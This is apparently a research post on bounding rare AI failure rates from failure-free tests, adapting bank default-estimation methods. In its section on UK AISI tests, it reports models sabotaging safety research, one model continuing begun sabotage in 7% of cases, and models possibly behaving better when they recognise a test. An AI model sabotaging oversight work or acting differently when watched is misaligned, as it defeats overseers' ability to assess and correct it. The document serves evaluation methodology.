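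Evaluators can remove false alarms by investigating every flag. *OptisampleTM*, a tool for planning disease tests in pig herds, assumes perfect specificity for this reason. The number of false alarms can also help show whether the grader works. A grader that wrongly flags 2% of harmless runs should produce about 60 flags in 3,000 runs of a perfectly safe model, so if it produces none, it may not be working.

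In an extreme example, *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared a commercial food-ordering agent's automatic quality gate with a human review of the same conversations. The gate flagged none of 100 conversations, while the review confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the underlying model wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the notes had no effect because the gate was programmed to respond only to crashes and a few fixed checks.

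Zhang and colleagues conclude that no correction can recover the true rate from a gate that never flags anything. This is right for an estimate, because zero divided by any sensitivity is still zero. An upper bound can be corrected, but only with good evidence that the sensitivity is well above zero. The gate caught none of the 23 defects, so its sensitivity to them could be zero, in which case the absence of flags puts no bound on the rate.

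Measuring sensitivity requires real failures. In the Gemma and Qwen experiments, a human reviewed 200 answers and judged 96 of them to be failures. The automated grader had caught 76% of those failures, and at that sensitivity the 0.99% bound becomes 1.3%. But 96 failures are a small sample. The 95% lower limit on the sensitivity is about 68%, which gives a bound of 1.5%. Combining two 95% limits guarantees only 90% confidence overall.

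### Trials from before a fix

Suppose the developer's first 3,000 runs produce three failures. The developer retrains the model to fix them, repeats the test and sees no failures. If we treat the runs as independent for simplicity, the second test gives a bound of 0.10%. Adding the 2,997 clean runs from the first test to get a bound of 0.05% would be wrong, because those runs came from a different model and leaving out its three failures makes it look better than it was. Counting all 6,000 runs and the three failures gives a bound of 0.13%, but that is a bound on the average of the old and new models' failure rates.

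Earlier clean runs are evidence about the new model only if the developer has good reason to think the fix made nothing worse. Fixes often make something worse. When Zhang and colleagues reviewed the ordering agent after a round of fixes, they found 14 more defect patterns, several of which were regressions of earlier fixes.

The new test should also use new scenarios. If the developer trained the model on the scenarios it failed, or adjusted its instructions until it passed them, rerunning them without a failure mostly shows that the model can now handle those scenarios, because a model that had learned only those cases would also pass.

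Each retest is another chance to see no failures by luck. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1% and none of the developer's fixes has any effect. Each test of 3,000 independent trials then has a 5% chance of showing no failures, so the chance that at least one of ten tests does is 40%. A developer who plans for up to ten attempts can divide the 5% by ten, as with separate bounds for several kinds of harm, so that each test without failures gives a bound of 0.18%. The developer should also report the failed attempts.

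### Hand-picked scenarios

The bound applies to the population of situations from which the scenarios were randomly sampled. Testers rarely sample at random and usually write scenarios they expect to be difficult, which can change the failure rate considerably. Among the Qwen prompts that had passed five runs, 41% of the tenth with the highest predicted risk failed in the longer test, compared with 16% overall.

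If the testers succeed in choosing difficult scenarios, the bound will probably be too high for ordinary use, which is the safer error. But the calculation doesn't show by how much, and the scenarios may still omit a whole type of use. If the omitted type makes up 1% of requests and the model always fails on it, the overall failure rate is at least 1%, and more testing on the other types can't reveal this. To apply the formula without arguing about how the chosen scenarios compare with ordinary use, the developer would need to draw scenarios at random from records of real use.

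### The UK AI Security Institute's sabotage tests

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage safety research, and found no confirmed sabotage. Each model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company, while another model simulated the users and tools. The paper doesn't give the number of scenarios or runs, so there is no n to put into the formula.

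The institute did publish a count for a later round with four other models. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports no unprompted sabotage in 297 distinct scenarios. It doesn't give the number of runs per scenario, but that number isn't needed if each scenario is counted once, which gives a 95% bound of 1.0% for each model. Combining the scenarios for all four into 1,188 trials, for a bound of 0.25%, would repeat the mistake of pooling different models.

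Even the 1.0% bound holds only if the 297 scenarios are independent, and they probably aren't. AISI varied the purpose of the research, the method and whether the work threatened to replace the model, so many scenarios share at least one of these. A model that objected to one research purpose might sabotage the research in every scenario with that purpose.

The grader's sensitivity is also unknown. In the April study, a grader model flagged a small share of the transcripts. The researchers reviewed a subset of the flagged transcripts and judged them all to be false alarms. Souly and colleagues note that the grader was hard to tune because they had no confirmed sabotage to tune it on. If the grader in the later round caught only 80% of real failures, the bound would rise from 1.0% to about 1.3%. Any flagged transcript that nobody has reviewed should count as a possible failure.

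Even if the number of runs in the April study were known, two features would make them hard to count as trials. The model running the simulation could return to an earlier point in a conversation and try a different approach, so one scenario could produce several branches. Branches that share a beginning are likely to be even more alike than separate runs, so it is safest to count them as one trial. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 also often refused the work. A refusal counts as a trial without sabotage if the developer wants to know how often a request leads to sabotage, but it is little evidence of what the model does when it accepts. If a model refused half of 297 scenarios, the bound on sabotage in the tasks it accepted would be about 2.0%. Refusals were close to zero for the two newest models in the later round, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7.

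The scenarios were also unrepresentative of ordinary research work. In the April study, the researchers based some on topics that had provoked unusual behaviour in earlier testing, and in most sets they told the simulating model to look for misalignment. This probably made sabotage more likely than in everyday use, although a model that recognised the test might have behaved better than usual.

A second experiment in the later round shows how much the failure rate depends on the scenarios tested. UK AISI gave the models a work history in which sabotage had already begun and recorded whether they continued it. Mythos Preview, which had shown no sabotage in the 297 ordinary scenarios, actively continued it in 7% of cases. This doesn't contradict the 1.0% bound, which covers only scenarios like the original 297.

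## Setting bounds for types of use with few tests

A model can be safe in one type of use and unsafe in another, so a developer may want a separate bound for each. But dividing the tests leaves fewer for each type. With the earlier split of 280 office and 20 security scenarios, each counted as one independent trial, a test with no failures gives 95% bounds of 1.06% for office work and 13.9% for security.

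Banks have this problem with grades of borrower, because some grades contain few loans. Pluto and Tasche proposed most prudent estimation, which bounds the risk of a safer grade by assuming that the grade is as risky as every grade ranked below it. A bank can then calculate the bound from the riskier grades' data as well as the safer grade's own.

### The method step by step

Suppose an AI assistant works on a customer database, and a failure is deleting a customer's data without permission. The developer ranks three types of use from safest to riskiest: answering questions about records, correcting records, and merging duplicate records. It runs 100, 400 and 300 independent tests of these uses, respectively, and sees no failures. The numbers match the grade sizes in Pluto and Tasche's example of a loan portfolio with three grades.

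According to the ranking, the model fails no more often when answering questions than in the other two uses. In the worst case, it fails equally often in all three, so all 800 tests can be counted together. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate when answering questions is therefore 1 − 0.05^(1/800), or 0.37%.

Correcting records may be riskier than answering questions, so the 100 tests of answering questions can't lower its bound. At worst, correcting records is as risky as merging them, so the remaining 700 tests give a bound of 0.43%. The ranking sets no upper limit on the risk of merging, so only the 300 tests of merging count, and they give a bound of 0.99%.

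If the ranking is right, assuming equal risk can make a bound too high but not too low. When the riskier uses fail more often, 800 tests with no failures are less likely than they would be if the risks were equal.

The method also works when there are failures. In Pluto and Tasche's second example, the middle class has two failures and the riskiest has one. Each class's bound then comes from the exact binomial formula, using the failures and tests in that class and all riskier ones.

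| Use | Tests | Bound, no failures | Own tests only | Failures in second example | Bound | Own tests only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 100 | 0.37% | 2.95% | 0 | 0.97% | 2.95% |
| Correcting records | 400 | 0.43% | 0.75% | 2 | 1.10% | 1.57% |
| Merging duplicates | 300 | 0.99% | 0.99% | 1 | 1.57% | 1.57% |

The bound for answering questions rises from 0.37% to 0.97%, even though none of its own tests failed. This is still much lower than the 2.95% bound from its own tests alone. Adding other classes' data doesn't always lower the bound, however. If answering questions had 1,000 tests with no failures, those tests alone would give a bound of 0.30%, and adding the other classes' data, with its three failures, would raise it to 0.46%. The developer should choose which calculation to use before seeing the results, because reporting whichever bound is lower gives it two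 chances to be wrong.

The method doesn't lower the bound for the riskiest class. If security work is riskier than office work, the bound for office work falls slightly, from 1.06% to 0.99%, but the bound for security work stays at 13.9%. The only way to lower that bound is to run more security tests.

### When the ranking is wrong

Without any ranking, the 800 clean tests show with 95% confidence that the average failure rate over this mix of uses is below 0.37%. The ranking adds the claim that answering questions is no riskier than average. If that claim is false, the bound for answering questions can be badly wrong.

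Suppose the assistant is careful when merging records, because deletion is an obvious danger there, but careless when answering questions. It fails in 2% of question tests and never in the others. There is about a 13% chance that all 100 question tests will pass, in which case the developer will report a bound of 0.37%. Even three failures would give a bound of only 0.97%. The bound wouldn't reach 2% until there were ten failures, which almost never happens when the expected number is two. A bound meant to hold 95% of the time would therefore nearly always be too low for questions.

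### Class sizes and bounds in the wrong order

After a clean test, the differences between the bounds depend only on the class sizes. Tasche acknowledges that estimates for different grades can therefore be counterintuitively close. The bounds of 0.37% and 0.43% are close because there were only 100 tests of answering questions, so their closeness is not evidence that the two risks are similar. If the developer had divided the same 800 tests into 600, 100 and 100, the bounds would be 0.37%, 1.49% and 2.95%.

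The bounds also depend on how the developer chooses the classes. If it treated correcting and merging as a single class, the bound for merging would fall from 0.99% to 0.43% without any new evidence. The developer should therefore fix the classes before testing.

When there are failures, a riskier class can get a lower bound than a safer one. *Probabilistic Overview of Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* (Grigutis, 2023) gives an example with four classes of 400, 700, 250 and 150 borrowers, which have 2, 1, 3 and 1 defaults respectively. At 50% confidence, the bound is about 1.17% for the third class and 1.12% for the fourth, which is supposed to be the riskiest. At 75% confidence and above, the bounds are in the right order.

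The order can also reverse at 95%. If all three failures in the database example occurred in correcting records, the bound for correcting would be 1.10% and the bound for merging 0.99%. That result would be only weak evidence against the ranking, because if the two uses were equally risky, all three failures would fall among the 400 correcting tests about 19% of the time.

Pluto and Tasche do not say when such a reversal should count as evidence against the ranking. As a conservative workaround, they suggest adding imaginary defaults to the riskiest class until its bound is higher. One imaginary failure would raise the bound for merging to 1.57%. A less drastic solution is to give both uses the higher of the two bounds, 1.10%.

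### Is the method too conservative?

Tasche cites Kiefer (2007) for the complaint that the method is too conservative. The example with three defaults among 800 borrowers illustrates the complaint. The observed default rate is 0.375%, but the 95% bounds for the grades are 0.97%, 1.10% and 1.57%. Even at 50% confidence, they are 0.46%, 0.52% and 0.56%. A bank that used these bounds as its estimates would treat every grade as worse than the portfolio's observed average.

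As a remedy, Pluto and Tasche multiply all the bounds by one scaling factor. In the first version, the factor makes the bounds' average, weighted by class size, equal the observed default rate. In the second, it makes that average equal the upper bound for the whole portfolio. The table gives the results at 95% confidence.

| Class | No failures, unscaled | No failures, scaled to overall bound | Three failures, unscaled | Three failures, scaled to observed rate | Three failures, scaled to overall bound |
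|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safest | 0.37% | 0.22% | 0.97% | 0.29% | 0.74% |
| Middle | 0.43% | 0.25% | 1.10% | 0.33% | 0.84% |
| Riskiest | 0.99% | 0.58% | 1.57% | 0.47% | 1.22% |

Pluto and Tasche acknowledge that scaling the estimates to the observed default rate removes all the conservatism. The confidence level then affects only how far apart the classes' estimates are, and raising it from 50% to 99.9% lowers the safest class's estimate from 0.33% to 0.27%. Scaling also fails for a record with no defaults, because it would reduce every estimate to zero. If a bank left such records unscaled, a portfolio with no defaults would get higher estimates than one with three.

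They prefer the second version, which works with or without defaults and keeps some caution. But its figures are no longer 95% bounds for the individual classes. When a test shows no failures, multiplying the bounds by a factor below 1 is equivalent to lowering the confidence level. Here the factor is about 0.59, so the scaled figures are roughly 83% bounds.

Scaling makes sense for a bank that needs its estimates to add up to a plausible total, but a bound for a release decision should not be scaled. For the total number of failures across all uses, the pooled bound (0.37%) is better than an average of the class bounds (0.63%), as long as the mix of uses stays the same.

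For AI, excessive caution is the smaller worry. The method is cautious about everything except the ranking, which it takes as given.

### What could justify a ranking

Researchers who study drug doses often assume that the chance of a response never falls as the dose rises. *Centered Isotonic Regression* (2017) uses this assumption to estimate response rates and their intervals from small samples. The assumption usually has a biological basis. Types of use for an AI model rarely have a natural order, as doses do, so the developer has to argue for one.

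The best argument for ranking one use's failure rate above another's is that the first use contains the second. If every merging job starts with the same kind of question that users also ask on its own, and the model handles that question in the same way, then merging gives the model all the same opportunities to fail and some more. The argument is weaker if the model behaves differently when it knows that a merge is coming. Ranking uses only by how much damage a failure would do doesn't work, because the method needs them ranked by failure rate.

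Results from earlier models are another possible basis for the ranking. If several earlier models deleted data more often when merging than when answering questions, the new model may do the same. The developer could also look at a milder, more common failure in the new model, such as changing a record without asking. This would support the ranking only if the mild and serious failures have similar causes.

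*Order-Restricted Tests for Stratified Comparisons of Binomial Proportions* (Agresti and Coull, 1996) presents tests for whether a response becomes more common at higher drug doses, using data from several medical centres. A developer could apply these tests to failure rates by treating types of use as the doses and earlier models as the centres. However, the tests compare "no difference" with "a rising rate", so they assume the order is right if there is a difference. To find out whether the order is wrong, the developer should also compare neighbouring types of use and look for cases where the failure rate falls instead of rising.

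Without such data, a ranking is expert opinion. Kiefer (2009), in *Default estimation for low-default portfolios*, argues that no amount of data processing can make up for missing information and that analysts should incorporate expert opinion formally. The method of most prudent estimation already relies on expert opinion for its ranking, but treats the ranking as certain. If an expert is only 80% sure of the ranking, a bound that relies on it can't have 95% confidence.

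A ranking also applies to only one kind of failure. For example, answering questions may be the use least likely to cause accidental deletion but most likely to reveal private information.

### When no ranking is justified

The simplest alternative is to bound each use on its own tests, which gives 2.95%, 0.75% and 0.99% in the clean example. The 2.95% bound, for answering questions, is about eight times the 0.37% obtained with the ranking. Reaching 0.37% without the ranking would take 700 more clean tests of that use.

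A partial ranking can still help. If the developer has good reason to think that answering questions is the safest use but can't rank the other two, it can keep the 0.37% bound for answering questions, because that calculation doesn't depend on the order of the riskier uses. It can then use 0.75% and 0.99% for the others.

If the mix of uses in deployment will match the mix in the test, the developer can also report the overall bound of 0.37% without any ranking. But it must not present this as a bound for each use. For someone who only asks the assistant to merge records, the lowest justified bound is 0.99%.

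### How an outside reviewer could use the bounds

A reviewer may want to compare such bounds with a developer's own estimates. *Posterior-Based Estimation and Benchmark-Based Validation of Probability of Default* (Komarovaitė, 2026), a master's thesis at Vilnius University, proposes a framework for doing this with banks. The framework applies most prudent estimation to the individual classes and compares the results with the bank's estimates.

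The first takes the logarithm of the ratio of the upper bound to the bank's estimate and converts it to a score from 0 to 3. An estimate at or above the bound scores 0, and one that is a third of the bound or less scores 3. Scores below 1 are green, scores from 1 to 2 are yellow, and scores above 2 are red. Yellow therefore starts when the bound is about 1.44 times the estimate, and red when it is about 2.08 times.

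The second is Bayesian and calculates the probability that the true default rate is above the bank's estimate. Up to 50% is green, up to 75% is yellow, and anything higher is red.

The two measures can give different ratings. Suppose the database developer claims a failure rate of 0.5% for merging. The 95% bound of 0.99% is about twice the claim, so the claim is yellow on the first measure. With a uniform prior, the probability that the true rate exceeds 0.5% is about 22%, so the claim is green on the second. A claim of 0.1% would be red on the first measure and yellow on the second. The first is more suitable for a release decision, since a claim can be green on the second when it has almost a 50% chance of being too low.

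A red light means that the tests are too few to support a claim, not that the claim is false. Pluto and Tasche doubted that their bounds would add much to validation, because a bank's estimates of average default rates would normally be well below the bounds. This objection is weaker when a developer presents its figure as an upper limit. The developer would need about 2,080 clean tests of merging to get a green light for a limit of 0.1%.

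Komarovaitė tried the framework on two simulated portfolios, and the verdicts depended heavily on the settings. In the portfolio with no defaults, the bank's estimate for the first year was 1.16% and the 99% bound was 1.50%, so the estimate was rated green. When Komarovaitė raised the assumed correlation between borrowers from 0.12 to 0.24, the bound rose to 4.69% and the rating changed to red, although the default record was the same. The estimate was green against the 75% bound at both correlations. A reviewer should therefore fix the confidence level and the correlation before seeing the developer's estimate.

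## Computing the bound when all copies share a common factor

The bound in Komarovaitė's simulated portfolio tripled when the assumed correlation between borrowers doubled. The same can happen with copies of one AI model, which have even more in common than borrowers do. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, treat a shared foundation model as a risk that adding more AI agents does not reduce.

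Counting each scenario once is a good enough correction when only runs of the same scenario have correlated outcomes. It is too weak if something affects all 300 scenarios, such as a tool that happened to work well in the week of the test, because the whole test is then a single cluster. To calculate a bound in this case, Pluto and Tasche used the Vasicek model, which needs one more number, the latent correlation ρ.

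### How the model produces correlated failures

The Vasicek model gives each trial i a score with two parts:

X_i = √ρ·S + √(1 − ρ)·ξ_i

S is the common factor, which has the same value for every trial in the test. ξ_i is the trial's own noise. S and all the ξ_i are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The trial fails if its score is at or below a threshold:

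√ρ·S + √(1 − ρ)·ξ_i ≤ Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw is at most x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, which turns a probability into a threshold. For p = 1%, the threshold is −2.33.

The two parts of the score have variances of ρ and 1 − ρ, which add up to 1, so the score is a standard normal draw. It therefore falls at or below the threshold with probability p, and trials fail at the same average rate whatever the value of ρ. The correlation between the scores of any two trials is ρ, so changing ρ only changes how much the trials tend to fail together.

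Vasicek (2002), in *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value*, derived the model from borrowers' finances. A borrower defaults if its assets are worth less than its debt when the loan falls due, and the common factor can be something like an economic index. An AI model has no assets, so here the score is used only to produce correlated failures. S stands for whatever the trials share, and failures are rare when S is high.

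### The failure rate for one value of the factor

Suppose S takes the value s. Moving the common part to the other side of the inequality and dividing by √(1 − ρ) shows that the trial fails if:

ξ_i ≤ (Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ·s) / √(1 − ρ)

Because ξ_i is a standard normal draw, the probability of this is:

G(p, ρ, s) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ·s) / √(1 − ρ))

G is the failure rate for a given s, and its average over all values of s is p. For example, if p is 2.78% and ρ is 0.12, G is 0.27% when s is 2 and 9.6% when s is −2.

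This is the definition of G in Tasche's paper. The preprint by Pluto and Tasche omits the outer Φ from its definition of G in the formula for portfolios with a few defaults. Without the Φ, G is a threshold, usually negative, and the formula fails. Grigutis included the Φ and got the same figures as Pluto and Tasche apart from rounding, so the mistake didn't affect their results. Pluto and Tasche also write + √ρ·s in one place, which gives the same bound because the distribution of S is symmetric about zero.

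Once s is fixed, the trials differ only in their own noise, which is independent from trial to trial. The failures are then independent too, each with probability G, and n trials are all clean with probability (1 − G)^n. The testers don't know s, so the chance of a clean test is the average of this over all values of s, weighted by φ(s), the standard normal density:

P(clean) = ∫ φ(s) × (1 − G(p, ρ, s))^n ds

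### The procedure

1. Choose the confidence level γ, the latent correlation ρ and the number of trials n. The value of ρ has to come from outside the test, since a clean record contains almost no information about it.
2. Pick a candidate for p and calculate the integral numerically.
3. If the result is above 1 − γ, try a higher p. If it is below, try a lower one. Stop when they are equal.

The search always works because there is exactly one solution, as Pluto and Tasche prove. Raising p raises G for every s, which makes a clean test less likely. Pluto and Tasche also prove that the solution is never below the bound for independent trials, so that bound is a good starting point.

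A spreadsheet is enough for the calculation. In Excel, NORM.S.INV gives Φ⁻¹, NORM.S.DIST gives Φ and φ, and Goal Seek can do the search. The table checks the candidate p = 2.78% for 300 trials and ρ = 0.12. It uses only whole-number values of s, which happens to be accurate enough here, but steps of 0.1 are safer in general.

| s | Weight φ(s) | Conditional failure rate | Chance that 300 trials are clean | Weight × chance |
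|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 5.4% | 9.6% | about 0 | about 0 |
| −1 | 24.2% | 4.7% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 0 | 39.9% | 2.1% | 0.19% | 0.08% |
| 1 | 24.2% | 0.80% | 9.0% | 2.19% |
| 2 | 5.4% | 0.27% | 44% | 2.38% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 0.08% | 78% | 0.35% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 94% | 0.01% |

The last column adds up to 5.0%, so 2.78% is the 95% upper bound. If the trials were independent, it would be 0.99%.

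If the test recorded k failures, the probability of at most k failures replaces (1 − G)^n. This probability is the binomial sum used for independent trials, with G in place of p. The rest of the procedure stays the same.

Simulation can replace the search. Grigutis shows that the bound is a quantile of a distribution that combines the common factor with the trials' own noise. For a test with no failures, one simulates many tests of n trials and records the lowest score in each. The 95th percentile of these lowest scores is the threshold, and applying Φ to it gives the 95% bound. For a test with k failures, the method uses the (k + 1)th lowest score from each simulated test instead.

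Two extreme cases are useful for checking a program. If ρ = 0, G equals p for every s, and the integral becomes (1 − p)^n, which gives the bound for independent trials. As ρ approaches 1, the trials' own noise disappears and they all fail or all pass together. The probability of a test with no failures then approaches 1 − p for any n, so in the limit n trials give the same upper bound as one trial, which is a failure rate of 95% at 95% confidence.

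### Clean tests and lucky conditions

The table shows how a model with an average failure rate of 2.78% can get through 300 trials without a failure, mainly when conditions happen to be favorable. Values of s of 1 or more have only 30% of the weight, but they account for nearly all of the 5% chance of a clean test. In clean tests, the conditional failure rate averages about 0.5%, less than a fifth of the overall average.

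If the trials were independent, a model would need good luck in 300 separate trials to pass. With a common factor, one lucky draw of s can make failure unlikely in all 300 at once. Some draws of s make failures more common than average, but a test run in such a period will probably record failures, so a clean test is more likely to come from a period when failures are less common.

Tasche's paper illustrates the effect with real data from the rating agency Moody's. Among the companies and other borrowers that Moody's rated as investment grade from 1990 to 2010, there were 54 defaults in 53,630 borrower-years, an average rate of 0.10%. At that rate, if defaults were independent, a year with about 3,000 borrowers would have no defaults only about 5% of the time. Moody's rated about 3,000 such borrowers each year from 2001 to 2010, and four of those ten years had no defaults.

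Two of those years were 2006 and 2007, which together had 6,190 borrower-years and no defaults. Someone who treated these borrower-years as independent trials would have calculated a 95% upper bound of 0.05% on the annual default rate, half the average for the whole period. In 2008, 14 of 3,133 borrowers defaulted, or 0.45%.

### How much the bound rises

Pluto and Tasche calculated bounds for ρ = 0.12, the lowest value in Basel II's formula for corporate loans. Their figures for 300 and 700 borrowers with no defaults also apply to 300 and 700 trials with no failures.

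| Confidence level | 300, independent | 300, ρ = 0.12 | 700, independent | 700, ρ = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.23% | 0.37% | 0.10% | 0.17% |
| 75% | 0.46% | 0.92% | 0.20% | 0.45% |
| 90% | 0.76% | 1.89% | 0.33% | 0.96% |
| 95% | 0.99% | 2.78% | 0.43% | 1.45% |
| 99% | 1.52% | 5.30% | 0.66% | 2.92% |
| 99.9% | 2.28% | 9.84% | 0.98% | 5.77% |

The common factor raises the bound more at higher confidence levels. For 700 trials, it multiplies the bound by 1.7 at 50% confidence and by almost six at 99.9%. A bound at a higher confidence level has to allow for luckier draws of s, and with a very lucky draw even a high average failure rate is hard to detect. Ignoring the factor therefore understates the bound less for a bank that works at 50% or 75% confidence than for someone deciding whether to release a model.

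It would be simpler to keep the formula for independent trials and raise the confidence level to compensate. Pluto and Tasche considered this but left open how to find the right level, which changes with the number of trials. In their figures, the correlated 95% bound for 300 trials is 2.78%, and the simple formula would need a confidence level of about 99.98% to reach it. For 700 trials, it would need about 99.996% to reach the corresponding bound. Finding the level requires the same integral that the shortcut was meant to avoid.

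A latent correlation of 0.12 nearly triples the bound, even though the correlation between failures in two trials is only about 0.02 when p is 2.78%. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warns that in the worst case, ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures could lead to "dangerously optimistic reliability claims".

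Most prudent estimation works as before, but with the new formula. With ρ = 0.12, the clean test in the database example gives 95% bounds of 1.31% for answering questions, 1.45% for correcting records and 2.78% for merging duplicates. With three failures, the bounds are 3.42%, 3.77% and 4.41%.

In the running example of 300 scenarios with ten runs each, the bound still depends on how many trials the ten runs count as. The table combines the correction for repeated runs with a common factor at ρ = 0.12.

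| Ten runs of a scenario count as | Effective trials | 95% bound, no common factor | 95% bound, ρ = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trials | 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.47% |
| 2.93 trials | 879 | 0.34% | 1.2% |
| 1 trial | 300 | 0.99% | 2.78% |

The middle row assumes that runs of the same scenario are equally similar whatever the value of the common factor. Making both corrections cautiously raises a developer's initial bound of 0.10% by a factor of 28, even though the test results are the same and show no failures.

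We can also account for missed failures by reducing the number of trials. If the grader catches 80% of failures and misses the rest at random, 300 trials count as about 240, and the bound rises from 2.78% to 3.3%.

### Diminishing returns from more trials

When trials are independent, doubling their number halves the bound. Tasche's results for records with a single failure show how much less a developer gains when all the trials share one draw of the factor. These are 90% bounds:

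| Trials | Independent | ρ = 0.18 | ρ = 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 3.08% | 8.32% | 10.73% |
| 250 | 1.55% | 5.15% | 6.98% |
| 500 | 0.78% | 3.17% | 4.52% |
| 1,000 | 0.39% | 1.94% | 2.91% |
| 2,000 | 0.19% | 1.19% | 1.87% |

At ρ = 0.24, doubling the trials from 1,000 to 2,000 lowers the bound only from 2.91% to 1.87%, about 36%. Halving the bound would take about three times as many trials. Even 2,000 trials give a higher bound than 250 independent ones.

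Likewise, for the clean test in the running example at ρ = 0.12, increasing the number of trials from 300 to 3,000 lowers the 95% bound from 2.78% to 0.47%, a factor of about six instead of the ten that independent trials would give. Reaching a bound of 0.1% would take about 22,000 trials, compared with 2,995 if they were independent.

More trials help less because they only reduce the uncertainty about G, the failure rate under the test conditions. With enough trials, the developer would know G almost exactly but still not know whether s was typical or unusually good.

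The Vasicek model may even be optimistic. Its bound keeps falling towards zero as the number of trials grows, because G is above zero for every value of s, so a long enough test will produce a failure even in very good conditions. A real common factor could remove failures completely. For instance, a model might delete data only when a certain tool returns a garbled reply, and the tool might work perfectly on the day of the test. If there are no failures on 5% of days, a test on a random day has at least a 5% chance of showing none, even if the model always fails on the other days. The 95% confidence bound on the average failure rate then can't fall below 95%, however many trials are run on one day.

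### Is one normal factor a reasonable assumption?

The Vasicek model has a single common factor, but a test could have several, such as the tools, the wording of the instructions and the behaviour of a simulated user. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision (2005) explains in *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* that it chose a one-factor model because it wanted the capital for a loan to depend only on that loan, not on the rest of the bank's portfolio. Essentially only one-factor models have this property. The committee added that its choice did not express a preference for this model over others. An AI developer does not need this property, so the committee's choice is little reason to use the model for AI.

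Pluto and Tasche offer a better argument, based on a theorem by Bruno de Finetti, which implies that a single factor is not very restrictive. If the trials are interchangeable, so that their order carries no information, then they behave as if one failure rate were drawn at random and independent trials were then run at that rate. This holds however many influences went into the rate. But the theorem does not determine how likely each rate is. The Vasicek model does so by assuming normal distributions, which the theorem does not justify.

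Vasicek tested the one-factor model against a simulation of a real bank's portfolio, with 479 loans of very different sizes and 14 common factors. The model fitted the large-loss tail of the distribution reasonably well. This only indirectly supports using the model after a clean test, because the chance of a clean test depends on the other end of the distribution, where the conditional failure rate is very low.

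Replacing the normal assumption shows how much it matters. Suppose the conditional failure rate follows a beta distribution, as in the earlier correction for repeated runs, with the same failure correlation as the Vasicek model has at its bound. The 95% bound then rises from 2.78% to about 3.3% for 300 clean trials, and from 0.47% to about 0.7% for 3,000. The gap is proportionally larger for the longer test because a smaller bound depends more on how often the conditional rate is close to zero, which is where the data are least informative. A report could reasonably give the bound for 3,000 trials as "about half a percent, or somewhat more", but two decimal places would overstate its precision.

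### Bayesian estimates become less stable

The average of the posterior distribution is more sensitive to the common factor than the bound is. For one failure in 1,000 trials and a uniform prior, Tasche's estimate of this average is 0.20% if the trials are independent, 1.70% if ρ is 0.18 and 2.72% if ρ is 0.24. Between independence and a ρ of 0.24, the average increases by a factor of almost 14 and the 90% bound by a factor of about 7.5.

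The choice of prior also matters more when copies share a common factor, because the test may have taken place in good conditions and so doesn't rule out high average failure rates as firmly. If trials are independent, the prior's treatment of high failure rates hardly matters. At ρ = 0.24, limiting the prior to rates below 1% lowers the estimate from 2.72% to 0.50%.

Tasche concludes that the Bayesian estimate responds sensibly to correlation. When the correlation is high, the estimate rises to between the 75% and 90% bounds. This is an advantage for a bank that wants to avoid choosing a confidence level. It also means that an AI developer estimating how many failures to prepare for needs to justify separately the highest failure rate the prior allows.

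### Testing under several draws of the factor

All these results assume that the whole test takes place under one value of s. Pluto and Tasche also consider a bank that follows the same borrowers for several years. Each year t has its own common factor S_t, and each borrower has new noise of its own every year. The chance of a clean record over T years is the average, over all the factors together, of the product of the yearly chances:

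(1 − G(p, ρ, s_1))^n × (1 − G(p, ρ, s_2))^n × … × (1 − G(p, ρ, s_T))^n

The factors in different years may be related, since a recession can last more than one year. Pluto and Tasche assume that the factors for two years d years apart have a correlation of ϑ^d. They choose ϑ = 0.3, so the correlation is 0.3 between neighbouring years and below 0.01 between the first and fifth. They call this choice an example and to some extent a matter of taste.

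For 300 borrowers followed for five years with no defaults, the 95% bound is 0.37% when ρ is 0.12, down from 2.78% after one year without defaults. Part of this drop comes from having five times as much data, since the bound would still fall to 0.81% if all 1,500 trials shared one draw of the factor. If all 1,500 were independent, it would be 0.20%.

| 1,500 clean trials, ρ = 0.12 | 95% bound |
|---|---|
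| All under one draw of the factor | 0.81% |
| 300 under each of five draws, ϑ = 0.3 | 0.37% |
| 300 under each of five independent draws | 0.31% |
| Each trial under its own independent draw | 0.20% |

Spreading the same trials over five periods more than halves the bound, because luck is much less likely to explain a clean record when s would have to be favourable five times. If every trial had its own independent draw of the factor, ρ would no longer matter. The factor would be part of each trial's own noise, and the simple formula would apply. With 300 separate draws, 300 clean trials give a bound of 0.99%. With a single draw at ρ = 0.12, it would take about 1,150 clean trials to reach the same bound.

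When the draws are independent, the developer can use the single-period procedure. The probability that all five periods are clean is the fifth power of the probability that one is, so the developer can set the one-period probability to the fifth root of 5%, about 55%. The 95% bound after five clean periods therefore equals the 45% bound after one.

When the draws are related, the integral has one dimension for each period, and simulation is the practical method. The R function *PTMultiPeriodPD*, documented on RDocumentation, computes the bound from the number of failures, the number of periods, the correlation between periods and ρ. By default, it gives a 90% bound from 1,000 simulations, which are too few for a precise result. Tasche used 160,000 simulations in an example with eight years of data, and his 95% bound of 1.19% had a standard error of about 0.01 percentage points. With 1,000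 simulations, the standard error would be about 0.14 points, more than a tenth of the bound.

In that example, new draws of the common factor lower the bound even when they are fairly correlated. Tasche spread 1,000 borrower-years with one default evenly over eight years, with ρ = 0.18 and a correlation of 0.6 between neighbouring years. The 90% bound was 0.86%, compared with 1.94% if the same record came from a single year and 0.39% if borrowers were independent.

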